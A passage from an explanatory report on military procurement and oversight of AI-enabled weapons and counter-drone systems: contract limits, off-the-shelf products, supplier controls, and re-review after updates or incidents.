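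According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's announcement as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. These rules make it harder to leave a request unanswered, but they also pressure officials to approve it. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a corrected version followed in November, so some details may have changed.

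The counterargument is that somebody still bears the risk of any behaviour the contract leaves out. If the contract requires only that a jammer stop enemy drones, a jammer that also blocks ambulance radios complies. The contractor gets paid, and the commander discovers the problem during an emergency. Goussac and Boulanin also warn that working closely with suppliers can let industry shape the military's requirements, when the point should be to question whether the military needs the product.

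#### Broad goals with strict limits

A buyer could leave the method open but set firm limits on harm. For the jammer, a contract with invented numbers might read:

1. In trials, the system shall break the control link of at least 80% of small drones within two kilometres, including types that the developer has never seen.
2. The system shall not transmit on any frequency in the protected list.
3. The system shall not transmit at more than 50 watts.
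4. The system shall stop transmitting within one second of a stop command.

The company can use any software it likes and keep improving it. A separate monitor can enforce the last three lines, because it only has to check frequency, power and time. This arrangement should satisfy most people on both sides, including those who want jammers that learn in the field.

A broad goal works less well for a drone that attacks vehicles, because a ban on attacking ambulances depends on software that recognises them. The buyer then has to specify how well that software must work and in what conditions, which brings back much of the detail that the broad goal was meant to avoid. Alternatively, the buyer could set cruder limits, such as allowing attacks only in an area that civilians have left, and accept a less useful weapon.

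Strict limits can also make a design hard to change. A jammer limited to 50 watts may be too weak if enemy drones become harder to jam. A limit is easier to revise sensibly if the contract records the reason for it, such as protecting soldiers near the antenna.

This compromise deals with how much detail a specification needs, but not with how many officials should have to approve the system or how long they may take. Standard limits for each class of system could help, since lawyers and safety engineers could examine them once and programmes could reuse them.

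### Products that already exist

When a ministry buys a ready-made product, the company has already decided what the product does, so a risk assessment can't shape the original specification. It can still affect which product the ministry chooses, what the ministry adds to it and where troops are allowed to use it.

These purchases are becoming more common. In Ukraine, military units can choose from more than 1,000 products in an online market. According to Goussac and Boulanin, products reportedly need a legal and ethical review first, though few details of the review are public. In the United States, a software instruction that took effect in September 2026 directs the department to look for existing software before developing or buying anything new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

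The British directive requires staff to identify the "military delta" for civilian robots and autonomous vehicles, meaning the difference between the conditions they were designed for and those of military use. Staff must then test the AI to find where its performance drops.

A civilian drone that inspects power lines works in good weather, with reliable satellite navigation and nobody trying to fool it. An army that wants to use it to find vehicles has to consider smoke, jamming and decoys. If tests show that jamming makes the drone lose its way, the army could buy a different drone, add a backup navigation system or keep this one away from jammers. It could also decide that no available product is safe enough and pay for a new one to be developed. It is more likely to consider developing a new one if it wrote down its essential safety limits before it looked at products.

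Ready-made software may also contain other companies' products. A program that recommends targets might use a general-purpose language model from a company that has no contract with the ministry. CSIS recommends that suppliers of larger AI systems disclose these components and the countries where the computers run, both when the contract is awarded and after any important change. Otherwise, the model the ministry tested could later be replaced without its knowledge.

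### When the supplier sets limits

Some suppliers limit how customers may use their AI, and a supplier that hosts a model may be able to turn it off. A military that uses the model then depends on the supplier's decisions. Constantin reports that the presidential memo of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models that the US military has deployed.

Such a rule makes sense for safety, because a headquarters that loses its targeting software during an operation may make worse decisions. But sometimes the supplier is the first to find a dangerous fault. If it can't switch the software off, the contract needs another way to deal with the fault, for example: "The supplier shall report, within four hours, any fault that could cause an unintended engagement. The commander shall be able to suspend the affected function without stopping the rest of the system."

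CSIS suggests that British contracts set a minimum notice period before a supplier may withdraw or substantially change a service. It also suggests that a neutral third party hold copies of the model and its training data, so the ministry can recover them if the supplier fails or refuses to cooperate. To make much use of the copies, the ministry would also need documentation and staff trained to run the model.

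The limits a supplier places on its system can help make it safe. Suppose a company has trained its model to refuse to recommend individual people as targets, and a ministry's risk assessment relies on that refusal. If the ministry later obtains a version that doesn't refuse, the earlier assessment and tests no longer apply. The ministry should ask about all such limits before it writes the contract, decide which ones it needs and make those its own requirements, so that they still apply if the supplier changes its policy.

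### After an update or an incident

Under the US directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs new approvals from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ substantially from those the officials originally approved. The rule doesn't cover unmodified weapons, but their original assessments may also go out of date, for example if an enemy starts to hide lorries among civilian traffic. For such cases, the directive requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.

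The directive doesn't define "substantially". CSIS proposes that the British ministry publish criteria to separate routine updates from material changes. Retraining a model on new data from the same kind of operation would be routine and get a quicker check. A new kind of model or a new kind of operation would need the full process. The CSIS brief cites the European Defence Agency's finding that defence AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time.

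Routine updates can add up to a large change. If each of 12 monthly updates makes a drone slightly more likely to fire, no single update may look important. Testers should therefore compare each version with both last month's version and the one that officials last approved.

The US memo on drone defences has a similar gap. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids wasted work when two identical bases buy the same jammer. But if the second base is next to a civilian airport, the jammer gets a new review only if someone decides that the base's surroundings count as a material change.

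CSIS wants contracts to list in advance the events that trigger a decision on retraining, such as falling performance, operators' incident reports and changes in the surroundings, and to name the person who decides. Contracts should also set aside money for monitoring and retraining, because companies are unlikely to do years of extra work unpaid. According to the Lieber Institute article, the government also needs a contractual right to repeat its legal review and to make the supplier carry out any resulting changes.

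Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and attacks it. The commander can immediately require an operator to approve every attack near farmland. Engineers then add the case to the hazard record and look for the cause. The supplier should fix the software if it failed to meet a requirement. If it met them all, the requirements were incomplete, and the government will probably have to pay to add one, such as a limit on how often the drone may mistake farm machinery for a weapon. Testers then add tractors to the trials, and the commander keeps the restriction until the new version passes.
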